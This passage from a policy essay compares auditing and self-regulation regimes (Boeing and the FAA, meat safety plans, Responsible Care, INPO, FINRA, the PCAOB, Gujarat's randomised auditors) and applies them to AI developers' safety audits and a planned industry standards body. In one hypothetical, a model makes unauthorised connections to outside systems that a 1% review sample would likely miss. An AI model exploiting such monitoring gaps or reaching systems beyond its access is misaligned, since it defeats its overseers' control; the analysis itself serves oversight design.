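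Congress kept the system but changed its terms in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and the FAA must approve each authorised representative individually. The law provides penalties for managers who interfere with the representatives' work. In February 2024, an expert panel that Congress had ordered found that Boeing had made interference less likely, but that managers could still retaliate against them through decisions on pay and layoffs.

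The FAA has also begun to hand some work back to Boeing. It stopped letting the company issue the final certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, and for 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it allowed Boeing to issue some of them again, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. These certificates confirm that a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly, so the inspections for them would not catch a flaw in the design. But alternating gives the FAA a simple way to compare Boeing's inspections with its own.

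### Would a better checker have helped?

One way to tell whether a bad audit resulted from biased terms or from a biased or uninformed auditor is to ask whether a skilled, honest and independent auditor would have reached the same verdict under the same terms. If so, the terms were the problem.

| Case | New checker, same terms | Same checker, better terms |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's phone manufacturers | Would also find no exceptions to the weaker control | Would have kept reporting the lack of monitoring |
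| German banks | Supervisors were already independent, and the estimates were still too low | A floor limits the gain from a low estimate |
| Food additives | Might reject some additives; nobody has measured how many | Little change, since the law already defines "safe" |
| Rana Plaza | Would also leave out the structure | Engineers might have found the faults |
| Boeing | Might have passed on the 2016 concerns | A duty to share test results would have exposed the four-second assumption |

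In the Facebook, German bank and Rana Plaza cases, the main problem was a biased yardstick. Facebook rewrote a control after a poor result, the banks entered low numbers into a formula they could not change, and a retailers' association left a risk out of the standard used at Rana Plaza. None of this required a corrupt auditor, and Facebook's auditor had even reported the problem.

In the food case, the standard is sound enough, and the doubt is about the people applying it, who have clear conflicts of interest. But this case has the least evidence of actual harm, since no researcher has shown that independent experts would have decided differently. Better evidence that results are distorted when the audited party chooses and pays its auditor comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the legal limits on pollution stayed the same throughout.

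Boeing belongs partly in both groups. Its representatives had a conflict of interest, but the main problem was that the FAA lacked information. FAA engineers had never heard of one simulator test, and more independence would not have changed that. Boeing's classification of MCAS also affected how closely anyone examined the system. Outside reviewers of AI models have the same difficulty when the developer decides which test results to share.

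## When is the audited party the right one to write the standard?

Some laws require companies to write their own safety rules. Since the late 1990s, for example, American meat and poultry plants have had to write and follow a food safety plan, and government inspectors check them largely against that plan. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, named this approach and worked out when governments should prefer it to writing detailed rules themselves.

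### A law that requires a plan

Regulators usually require either a technology, such as a chimney filter, or a result, such as keeping pollution below a set limit. Management-based regulation instead requires each company to study the hazards in its own operations and plan how to control them. It may also require the company to carry out the plan and keep records.

A sausage maker, for instance, has to draw a flow chart of its production and list what could go wrong at each stage. It picks the points where it can remove or reduce a hazard, such as the oven, and sets a limit for each, such as a minimum temperature. It also decides how often to check the temperature and what to do if it is too low. Regulators publish examples but leave these choices to the plant. Inspectors from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) can read the plant's plan and records, and take their own samples.

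Coglianese and Lazer base their advice on how much companies differ and how easily a regulator can measure the results:

| | Results easy to measure | Results hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Companies similar and slow to change | Prescribe a technology or a result | Prescribe a technology |
| Companies varied or changing quickly | Prescribe a result | Require a plan |

Fresh meat belongs in the bottom right cell, because plants vary widely and meat sometimes has to ship before the laboratory results arrive. Chemical accidents belong there too, because they are so rare that a dangerous factory can go years without one.

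### What companies know and what they may leave out

The main argument for company-written plans is that staff know things an inspector would miss, such as which machine is unreliable or how a new supplier has changed the process. Coglianese and Lazer add that managers are more likely to follow rules they consider reasonable, and that they usually see their own rules that way.

But the hazards that only insiders can spot are also the easiest to leave out of a plan, as Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge. A company can even avoid discovering them. Suppose a safety study costs $50,000 and has a 10% chance of finding a change that would save the company $1 million. The expected saving is $100,000, so the study is worth doing. Now suppose the study also has a 10% chance of finding a hazard that would cost $2 million to fix, and the company must by law fix any hazard it finds. The expected cost of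 repairs is $200,000, so the company is better off not doing the study.

This example, adapted from theirs, shows why a law that enforces plans usually has to require the study as well. An AI developer that had promised to withhold any model it found dangerous would have a similar reason to test its models less.

Insiders also overlook risks. In 2018 a self-driving car killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not identify her, and the human monitor was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. That is a guess, but someone who had not built the car might well have thought to ask.

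Knowing how to control a risk does not qualify a company to decide how much of it other people should bear. The sausage maker chooses its oven temperature, but it doesn't decide how many customers may fall ill. AI developers' safety frameworks often cover both kinds of decision. A developer's knowledge is a good reason to let it design its own safeguards, but a poor reason to let it decide what chance of a catastrophe is acceptable.

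### Do fixed rules go stale?

Coglianese and Crum argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for regulators to rely mainly on fixed rules. The same law might have to cover film recommendations and cancer screening, and a developer can change a product's behaviour by retraining it. Even a sensible rule can fail. For example, a ban on using race as a variable would not stop a model from discriminating by zip code, which often correlates with race, and it could stop the developer from finding and correcting the discrimination.

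They accept that some rules can be fixed. A car's AI-assisted brakes can undergo the same test as any other brakes, and the law could require a chatbot to give crisis hotline details to someone who asks about self-harm. The argument is therefore strongest for general-purpose models and weaker for software with one well-defined task, such as ranking job applicants.

Company rules can also change too easily. A company that can update its safety framework for good technical reasons can also relax it when compliance becomes inconvenient. The FDA's approach to seafood is a reasonable compromise. The agency publishes detailed guidance on acceptable controls but lets a company use different ones if the company can show scientifically that they are adequate.

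### Better meat, bad plans

The USDA found less *Salmonella* in meat and poultry after plants had to write plans. The share of contaminated samples fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Between 1996 and 2001, illnesses from the seven food-borne bacteria that US health officials tracked fell by 23%.

Yet many of the plans were bad. When the USDA reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44. Of those, 42 had not fully analysed their hazards, the task that the companies' superior knowledge was supposed to improve.

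Part of the explanation may be that the USDA also tested meat for *Salmonella* and *E. coli* against limits it had set itself. Even a plant with a poor plan therefore had a reason to keep its meat clean. Coglianese and Lazer present the before-and-after figures as suggestive. The figures have no comparison group, and the effect of the plans can't be separated from that of the tests.

The USDA also had trouble judging the plans. It had inspectors in every plant, but they could only check whether the plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in its two largest inspection offices thought reviewing all the plans in their areas could take up to five more years. The FDA had fewer inspectors and visited fish processors only once a year. On about half of its visits, the production line it had chosen to inspect was not running, so the inspector just read the paperwork.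 Three years after the rules took effect, most fish processors' plans still did not comply.

### Toxic chemicals in 14 states

The evidence on pollution is better because it includes a comparison group. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied 14 states that adopted management-based rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, she compared changes at plants covered by these rules with those at plants elsewhere. The covered plants cut the total weight of toxic chemicals they released by more, and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source.

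The comparison matters because pollution was falling anyway. Massachusetts credited its law with at least part of an 87% fall in toxic emissions in the 1990s, but other New England states without similar programmes also did better than the national average. The comparison is still imperfect, because the 14 states chose to adopt these rules and may have differed from the others in ways that also reduced pollution.

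Another weakness is that plants report their own releases, so a lower figure could mean less pollution or less honest reporting. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of pollution-prevention plans, notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can verify them.

The Massachusetts law was also mild. A state-authorised planner had to certify each company's plan, but the company did not have to follow it, and the public could not read it. About 80% of the facilities in one survey still reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. The state expected this because using less of an expensive chemical often saves money, so the law mainly had to make companies look for the savings.

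Pollution prevention is therefore a favourable case. A bank, by contrast, saves money by reporting that its loans are safer than they are, and German banks did so even though supervisors had approved their models. AI developers have mixed incentives. A chatbot that insults customers is bad for business, so its developer has good reason to look for the fault. But if a developer finds that its best model could help someone make a biological weapon, it may have to delay a profitable release.

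### Which companies keep their promises?

A public promise gives outsiders something to check, and a company that breaks it risks embarrassment or worse. This is a good reason to encourage companies to publish their own rules, provided they follow them.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) tested when companies follow through on commitments to police themselves, using a sample of US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities that had made such a commitment were more likely to follow through if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of obeying the law.

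The two findings about enforcement concern different things, so they need not conflict. A company that regulators inspect regularly can expect them to notice a broken promise, while one that makes a promise to escape a penalty may lose interest in keeping it once the threat has passed. Short and Toffel think enforcement can either support or undermine a company's own sense that it ought to comply. Their study was not an experiment, though, and regulators may have threatened the companies that were least likely to keep a promise anyway.

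The finding about companies with poor records most weakens the case for company-written standards, since those companies most need to improve. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement. Good results at a careful AI developer that volunteers for reviews would therefore be weak evidence of how a careless one would behave under the same system.

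The finding about competitors also bears on Anthropic's main reason for weakening its promise to pause, which was that less careful companies might carry on. That reason would be less persuasive if a regulator watched every developer closely.

### The developers' own account of outside assessment

AI developers have published a version of the case for flexibility. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are the companies under assessment, and Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes practices that they use or have considered. It gives outside assessors three functions:

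- **Confirmation:** the assessor repeats the developer's tests, or judges whether its methods and reasoning support its conclusions.
- **Robustness:** the assessor tests the model with methods of their own, or tries to break its safeguards as an attacker would.
- **Supplementation:** the assessor lends the developer expertise or staff for its internal testing.

Only the first two are checks on the developer. A biologist who helps a company design its tests may make them much better, but anyone who reads that a "third party" was involved could easily mistake that help for an independent verdict.

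The Frontier Model Forum argues that the right mix of assessments depends on how close a model is to a dangerous level of capability, how the developer will release it, what expertise the developer already has and which risks are in question. Targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any threshold, while one near or past a threshold may need independent tests as well.

The argument for flexible assessments is sensible, though the members have an obvious interest in making it. Few organisations can do this work, and spending weeks testing a weak model for skills it clearly lacks would waste their time. A fixed procedure could also miss a new kind of risk. The Forum doesn't limit assessors to checking paperwork. In its account of confirmation, assessors also ask whether a test of pathogen knowledge measures the ability to make a weapon or just general microbiology. For robustness,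 the assessor chooses the method.

The developer usually decides how close its model is to the threshold, using its own tests. If those tests underestimate the model, the developer will also conclude that it needs less outside scrutiny. Anthropic found that kind of weakness in some of its tests in its 2024 self-assessment. The context should affect the assessment, but someone other than the developer needs a say in what the context is. The assessor's three functions don't include setting or approving the threshold itself.

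### Does AI meet the conditions?

The evidence suggests that company-written standards work best when someone can check the results later, a regulator can reject a bad plan, outsiders can read the criteria, and companies expect enforcement. No study has tested all four conditions together. The case for publishing the criteria is the least certain, because Massachusetts kept its plans confidential.

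AI meets the first condition only in part. An auditor can calculate whom a hiring tool selected, and a regulator can find out how quickly a platform answered complaints. But nobody can wait for a biological attack to learn whether a developer set its threshold too high. Tests of a model's capabilities are the main substitute, and developers run most of them. Coglianese and Lazer recognise that when results are hard to measure, regulators may also find it hard to tell what good management looks like. A company-written plan is therefore hard to judge in the circumstances that best justify it.

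Regulators' power to reject a plan varies. Canada approves fish processors' plans in advance, whereas the FDA reviews them afterwards, partly because it has fewer resources. Coglianese and Crum suggest that regulators might require advance approval for AI systems with a bad record. California does not require anyone to approve a developer's safety framework. The EU's AI Office can challenge the reasoning of developers that sign the code of practice, but it would need staff who can judge whether a plan is good. The USDA lacked such staff even with an inspector in every plant.

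Publication is the condition AI comes closest to meeting, at least for audits of large online platforms and the safety frameworks that California requires.

Enforcement varies from place to place. The European Commission has fined X, but New York City mostly waited for complaints about hiring software, and California depends largely on companies and whistleblowers to reveal broken promises. Short and Toffel found that companies were most likely to keep their promises under close surveillance, and the approaches in New York City and California fall far short of that.

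## Can an industry body write standards for its own members?

In 2026 the leading AI developers, each of which had written its own safety framework, began planning to write standards together. A common standard could stop a developer from passing its audit by promising less than its rivals. But the companies under audit would still decide as a group how much to promise.

### The White House accord

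On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that a company with frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company should also ensure that its models do not hack into other systems.
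2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord is voluntary, although it mentions that governments might later turn its measures into law. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" but that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done.

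The outside auditor in the third layer has to start from controls that the company designed. Suppose a developer's staff review a random 1% of the actions a new model takes during testing. The auditor can confirm that they do. But if the model makes ten unauthorised connections to outside systems, the chance that staff see at least one is less than 10%. The accord expects companies to prevent this kind of access, so a bold auditor could object that 1% is too little. But the accord gives no figure to settle the argument, so the signatories would have to agree on one at their meetings.

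### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the signatories have a more ambitious plan. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026) reports that Hassabis expected most of the money to come from the industry, since the organisation would need highly skilled staff and a great deal of computing power.

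*Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that the essay prompted talks between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the talks were under way before Amodei publicly called in September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI has confirmed that it is working on the idea with the other two.

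By late September the planned body had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They had originally wanted federal oversight, but Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that this version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

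The Authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. It would also turn developers' existing voluntary promises into specific standards, according to *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. At the time of the report, the working group had not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself, as a centre in the US Commerce Department does now. The companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026, about becoming chief executive.

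Most of these details come from unnamed sources, and the plan could change before any launch. The largest gap in the reports is what would happen to a member that broke the rules.

### Why developers want a common rulebook

The best reason for a common standard is the collective action problem that Anthropic cited when it weakened its promise to pause. If every company has to run the same tests, none falls behind by running them. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar argument in September, when he welcomed coordination that would "make sure we have enough time to do this safely", as eNCA reports.

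An industry body's standards work only if they cover the companies most likely to rush. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against a standards body, and no Chinese developer is among the three companies planning this one. If a member thought an outsider was catching up, it would have the same reason to relax its standards that Anthropic had.

Developers also know more about testing these models than most officials do, and they can change a private standard faster than Congress can change a law. Some people outside the companies prefer private standards too, partly because they distrust the alternative. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. This is an argument against political control, but it doesn't favour a body run by the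 developers over one that is independent of both them and the president.

### Self-dealing, small rivals and undefined independence

Senator Bernie Sanders objected that companies could not be trusted to set safety standards and called for "binding international safety rules". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, wants legal liability and regulation. They worry about self-dealing, in which members would agree on whatever they already do or whatever costs them least.

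The companies reply that private standards need not replace law. Zuckerberg and Amodei both described the accord as a start. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act, a House proposal that would require developers to embed outside evaluators in their work. This support is some evidence that OpenAI is not just trying to avoid regulation, but it is weaker evidence that the Authority's own standards would be strict. Laws also often borrow the industry's definitions.

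Smaller developers worry instead that larger rivals will use safety rules to shut them out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He wrote that the real dispute is over who writes the rules and "who gets to participate". Gomez has an interest in the matter because he competes with these companies, but there is precedent for what he describes. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, whose model electrical code many American states and cities adopt, was due to vote on allowing plastic conduit for wiring. Steel conduit makers packed the meeting with about 230 new members who had joined to vote no, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the US Supreme Court held that the largest steel conduit maker could be liable under antitrust law for its part in this.

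Even a fair standard can favour large companies. A $2 million audit is 0.02% of revenue for a developer earning $10 billion a year, and 10% for one earning $20 million. One answer is to apply the strictest rules only to large companies with frontier models, as California does. But if business customers start to expect the Authority's approval for every AI product, small developers may have to pay for it anyway.

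A third criticism is that nobody has defined an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord sets no qualifications for auditors and no rules on conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both comply after audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and receive a favourable report. The gap Desai describes is real, though her own firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications.

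The Authority could close this gap by certifying auditors, but that would create another conflict, because the developers' own organisation would decide who was qualified to audit them. For example, if it required experience that people mostly get by working at a large AI company, it could exclude many of those most willing to criticise such companies.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators alone cannot change companies' behaviour. She also wants standards for measurement, a way to tell relevant outsiders about failed safety checks, and an obligation to fix the problems evaluators find. An industry body could provide all three if its members gave it the power.

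### Brokers write rules that a regulator must approve

The developers chose FINRA as their model, but FINRA has a supervisor that their plan lacks. FINRA writes rules on matters such as how brokers deal with customers and what records they keep. Federal law requires it to file its rules with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them for comment. Most cannot take effect until the SEC approves them, and the SEC can later change or delete them. FINRA's board also has more members from outside the industry than from inside it.

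Brokers who dislike FINRA's rules cannot leave, because with few exceptions a firm that trades securities for the public must be a member. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and expulsion usually ends the firm's business. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. The court thought that a private organisation probably could not hold that much power without government supervision.

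Supervision also helps protect members' agreements from antitrust law. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that members of the New York Stock Exchange could fix their commissions, which would normally be illegal, because Congress had put the exchange's rules under the SEC's control. AI developers that agreed to delay their next models could not rely on that precedent if no regulator supervised their agreement. Losing federal oversight may therefore have made the Authority less able to solve the problem that best justifies it.

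FINRA and the SEC both missed Bernard Madoff's vast fraud, which collapsed in 2008. Madoff's firm belonged to FINRA, but the fraud was in his investment advice business, which was outside FINRA's remit, so a good inspection of the brokerage could easily have missed it. The SEC had authority over the advice business and failed to uncover the fraud despite several detailed complaints.

### Accountants lose control of auditing standards

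The closest precedent for certifying auditors is the accounting profession. Until 2002, a committee of its professional body, the AICPA, wrote the standards for auditing American companies. The SEC could have overruled the committee but generally left the work to the profession. Large firms also reviewed each other's quality controls.

In December 2001 the energy company Enron went bankrupt after using affiliated entities to hide debt. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Within weeks of the bankruptcy, Andersen announced that a rival, Deloitte, had reviewed its quality controls and given them a clean report.

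Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The SEC appoints the board's five members, only two of whom may be accountants, and approves the board's standards and budget. A firm must register with the PCAOB to audit a company listed in the United States. The PCAOB inspects registered firms and can fine them or cancel their registration.

The Enron scandal is better evidence against letting accountants police themselves than against the standards they had written. Andersen had a conflict of interest and its staff shredded documents, which no auditing standard allowed. In 2003 the PCAOB adopted the AICPA's standards as a starting point, so the immediate change was in who could enforce and revise them. Some of those standards were still in force more than twenty years later.

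Government control of the PCAOB also means that a change of administration can quickly change how strict it is. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision. The PCAOB's chair resigned that July at the SEC's request. The board then postponed a new standard on audit firms' quality controls by a year, and in January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chair and three other new members. The PCAOB still writes the rules in 2026. An independent board that set AI audit standards would face the same difficulty if politicians appointed its members.

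The AICPA kept its role in other kinds of audit. Desai reports that the AICPA and a company called AIUC now offer a joint service that combines a SOC 2 audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

### Nuclear operators inspect each other

The nuclear industry is the best example of companies policing themselves with some success. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, but operators feared that one more accident at any plant could end the whole industry. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which every American nuclear operator joined.

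INPO writes its own standards, usually stricter than the legal minimum. Every couple of years it sends a team, including staff from other operators, to inspect each plant. The team gives the plant a grade but does not publish it. Chief executives learn how their plants compare at a private meeting, in front of their peers.

INPO cannot close a plant, but the operators' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, can fine an operator or shut its reactor. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO's early years, Joseph Rees argues that INPO depended on the NRC's power in the background. For years INPO had criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping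 on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board, and senior executives soon left.

Emergency shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s, but the NRC had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. INPO's peer inspectors and the NRC both missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost through the reactor's steel lid.

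Elon Musk has proposed something similar for AI. According to Rubio-Licht, he wants OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies to test each other's models before release. Rivals have the skill to find faults and a competitive reason to report them. But nuclear operators could share their methods with little risk to their business because they mostly sold electricity to different customers. An AI developer that opened an unreleased model to a competitor might give away its main advantage.

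### Chemical companies make promises without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American chemical trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and dealing with local communities. Companies had to adopt the codes to remain members. But in its first decade the programme did not require outside audits, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

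Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic emissions that American chemical plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected for a plant of its size and type, and tracked how members and non-members changed over time.

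Companies with higher emissions than expected were more likely to join. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made companies improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. A poor performer could join, benefit from the better reputation and do little else. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit penalties.

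The comparison was not an experiment, and companies that joined may have had harder problems to fix. Pressure on the whole industry could also have led non-members to clean up. But when Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later tried to correct for the differences between companies that joined and those that didn't, the result was harsher. They found that members' plants had toxicity-weighted pollution about 16% higher than if they had not joined.

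In a separate study, the same two researchers found that Responsible Care substantially reduced accidents. Companies have good reasons to prevent explosions, which kill staff and destroy equipment, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. An industry body for AI might likewise do well at stopping models from breaking into other companies' systems, because such break-ins lead to lawsuits and embarrassment. Members would have less reason to agree on expensive precautions against a catastrophe whose damage no developer could pay for. The chemical association later made outside certification compulsory.

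### Which precedent does the AI plan follow?

The Authority borrows its name and basic structure from FINRA, but the features that give FINRA its power are missing so far.

| | Who writes the rules | Who can veto them | What a member can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | A private body whose board has more outsiders than industry members | The SEC | Its right to do business with the public |
| Auditing standards before 2002 | The accountants' own body | The SEC, which rarely intervened | Mostly its reputation |
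| PCAOB | A board that the SEC appoints | The SEC | Its right to audit listed companies |
| INPO | The nuclear operators' own body | Nobody, but the NRC sets a legal minimum | Cheaper insurance and its standing with peers and the NRC |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The trade association | Nobody | In practice, very little |
| Standards Authority, as planned in September 2026 | A body that three developers are setting up | Nobody | Not yet decided |

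The plan most resembles INPO, Responsible Care and the accounting profession before Enron in who writes the rules. It could become more like FINRA if outsiders held most of its board seats.

On the veto, the AI industry's effort is closest to Responsible Care, because federal officials would have no say over the standards. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers British expertise to an industry-wide effort without seeking to impose requirements. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. A board would make up for the missing federal veto only if it could reject a weak standard. State laws and the EU's AI Act also make developers answer to regulators, as nuclear operators in INPO answered to the NRC. But these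 regulators have much less experience with AI than the NRC had with reactors, and none of them can shut down a developer as the NRC shut down Peach Bottom.

The hardest feature to classify is what a member would lose. A broker must belong to FINRA to trade, but a developer can release a model without joining any industry body. The Authority will resemble Responsible Care if it can only criticise or expel its members, though it could come to resemble INPO if insurers or large customers insist on its approval.

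None of the four is a good precedent for letting an industry body certify its members' auditors. Before Enron, auditors wrote their own rules, whereas under the AI plan the companies being audited would write them. FINRA has no such power over the firms that audit its members' accounts, because the PCAOB oversees those firms.

The Authority's standards could also acquire legal force without government approval. Illinois's audit law relies on generally accepted standards and best practices, and a standard backed by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would be an obvious candidate. But auditors may presume criteria to be suitable only when they come from a recognised body. To become one, a private committee of developers would have to publish its drafts, take comments from people outside the industry and show what it did with them.

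## Which changes to audits reduce the risk, and at what cost?

Most proposals for better audits take only one or two decisions away from the company being audited. The best evidence is about the company's choice of auditor.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring yearly environmental audits of factories that could pollute heavily. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the smoke and waste water, and reported to the state's Pollution Control Board. The formal safeguards were strong. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No audit firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the Board could close a factory that broke the pollution limits.

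Regulators, auditors and factories agreed that the reports were unreliable. A thorough audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($850), but plants paid about 24,000 on average, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements. Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit businesses because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, tested a different arrangement with the Board's help. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, randomly put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and left the others under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

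- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors, at a flat 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year.
- Technical staff from other institutions repeated the measurements after a random 20% of visits, typically six days later.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Under the old rules, 73% of auditors' readings for particulates, the dust and soot from boiler chimneys, showed plants only just complying, at between three-quarters of the legal limit and the limit itself. When independent teams repeated the measurements, only 19% fell in that range. Under the new rules, the figures were 39% for auditors and 14% for independent teams, so some false readings probably remained, but far fewer. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo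 and colleagues belong, reports an 80% fall in the likelihood of a false reading.

The plants also cut their emissions by 28% compared with plants under the old rules, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the change. J-PAL's *Improving Industrial Pollution Regulations in India* reports an effect of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly in water pollutants, which the regulator treats as a priority.

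The new system cost roughly $580 more per plant per year, including $400 for doing the audits properly and $180 for the repeat measurements. Duflo and colleagues valued the reduction in pollution at $7,275 per plant, using the charges that China and Colombia put on the same pollutants. They call both estimates tentative. They could not measure precisely what the plants had spent on cleaning up, so they could not rule out that the costs cancelled the benefits.

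The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The experiment also tested only the auditors' incentives. Gujarat had already fixed the pollution limits, and if each plant had set its own, an honest auditor could have confirmed that a heavily polluting plant met them. The new rules also didn't stop plants from avoiding the audit. About 30% of them submitted no report in either year, a share similar to that under the old rules, and these plants usually claimed that the requirement did not cover them. New York employers can likewise avoid an audit of their hiring software by claiming that the requirement does not cover them.

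Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the factory nor an official can influence the choice. The factory pays a fixed fee.

### Could someone else assign AI auditors?

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and decide which auditor examines which developer. A company could no longer replace a critical auditor with a friendlier one, as X may have done. But the fees would be opt-in, so a developer that expected a bad result could stay out unless a law or important customers required an audit.

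Research on other kinds of inspection supports not letting the audited party choose its auditor. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies in which car owners tended to stop using emissions testing stations that had failed their vehicles. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before. The drawback of rotating auditors regularly is that each new auditor may need months to learn how a large platform stores its data.

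Besides money, an AI company can offer an evaluator a job or repeat work. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, has published rules on its members' independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the rules overlook recent employment and pending job offers, and that an evaluator may go easy on a developer in the hope of being invited back. He identifies gaps in the rules but does not show that anyone has softened a result. If auditors were assigned at random, they could not win repeat work by going easy on a developer. Developers could still offer their auditors jobs, but the waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend for people moving between AI companies and audit firms would help.

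The repeat measurements used in Gujarat are the hardest part to copy. A second team there could take another sample from the same pipe. A second auditor can likewise recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratios, and the threat of a recheck should discourage careless or dishonest work. But no one can measure whether a developer's threshold for dangerous capabilities is too high, so two careful, honest auditors could disagree about it.

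### A board to write the criteria

If the company's criteria are the problem, someone else has to write them, and the gain could be large. In the earlier example of the seller's test, a body working for the buyer could have chosen the fully revealing test and raised the buyer's correct decisions from 70 to 100 out of 100.

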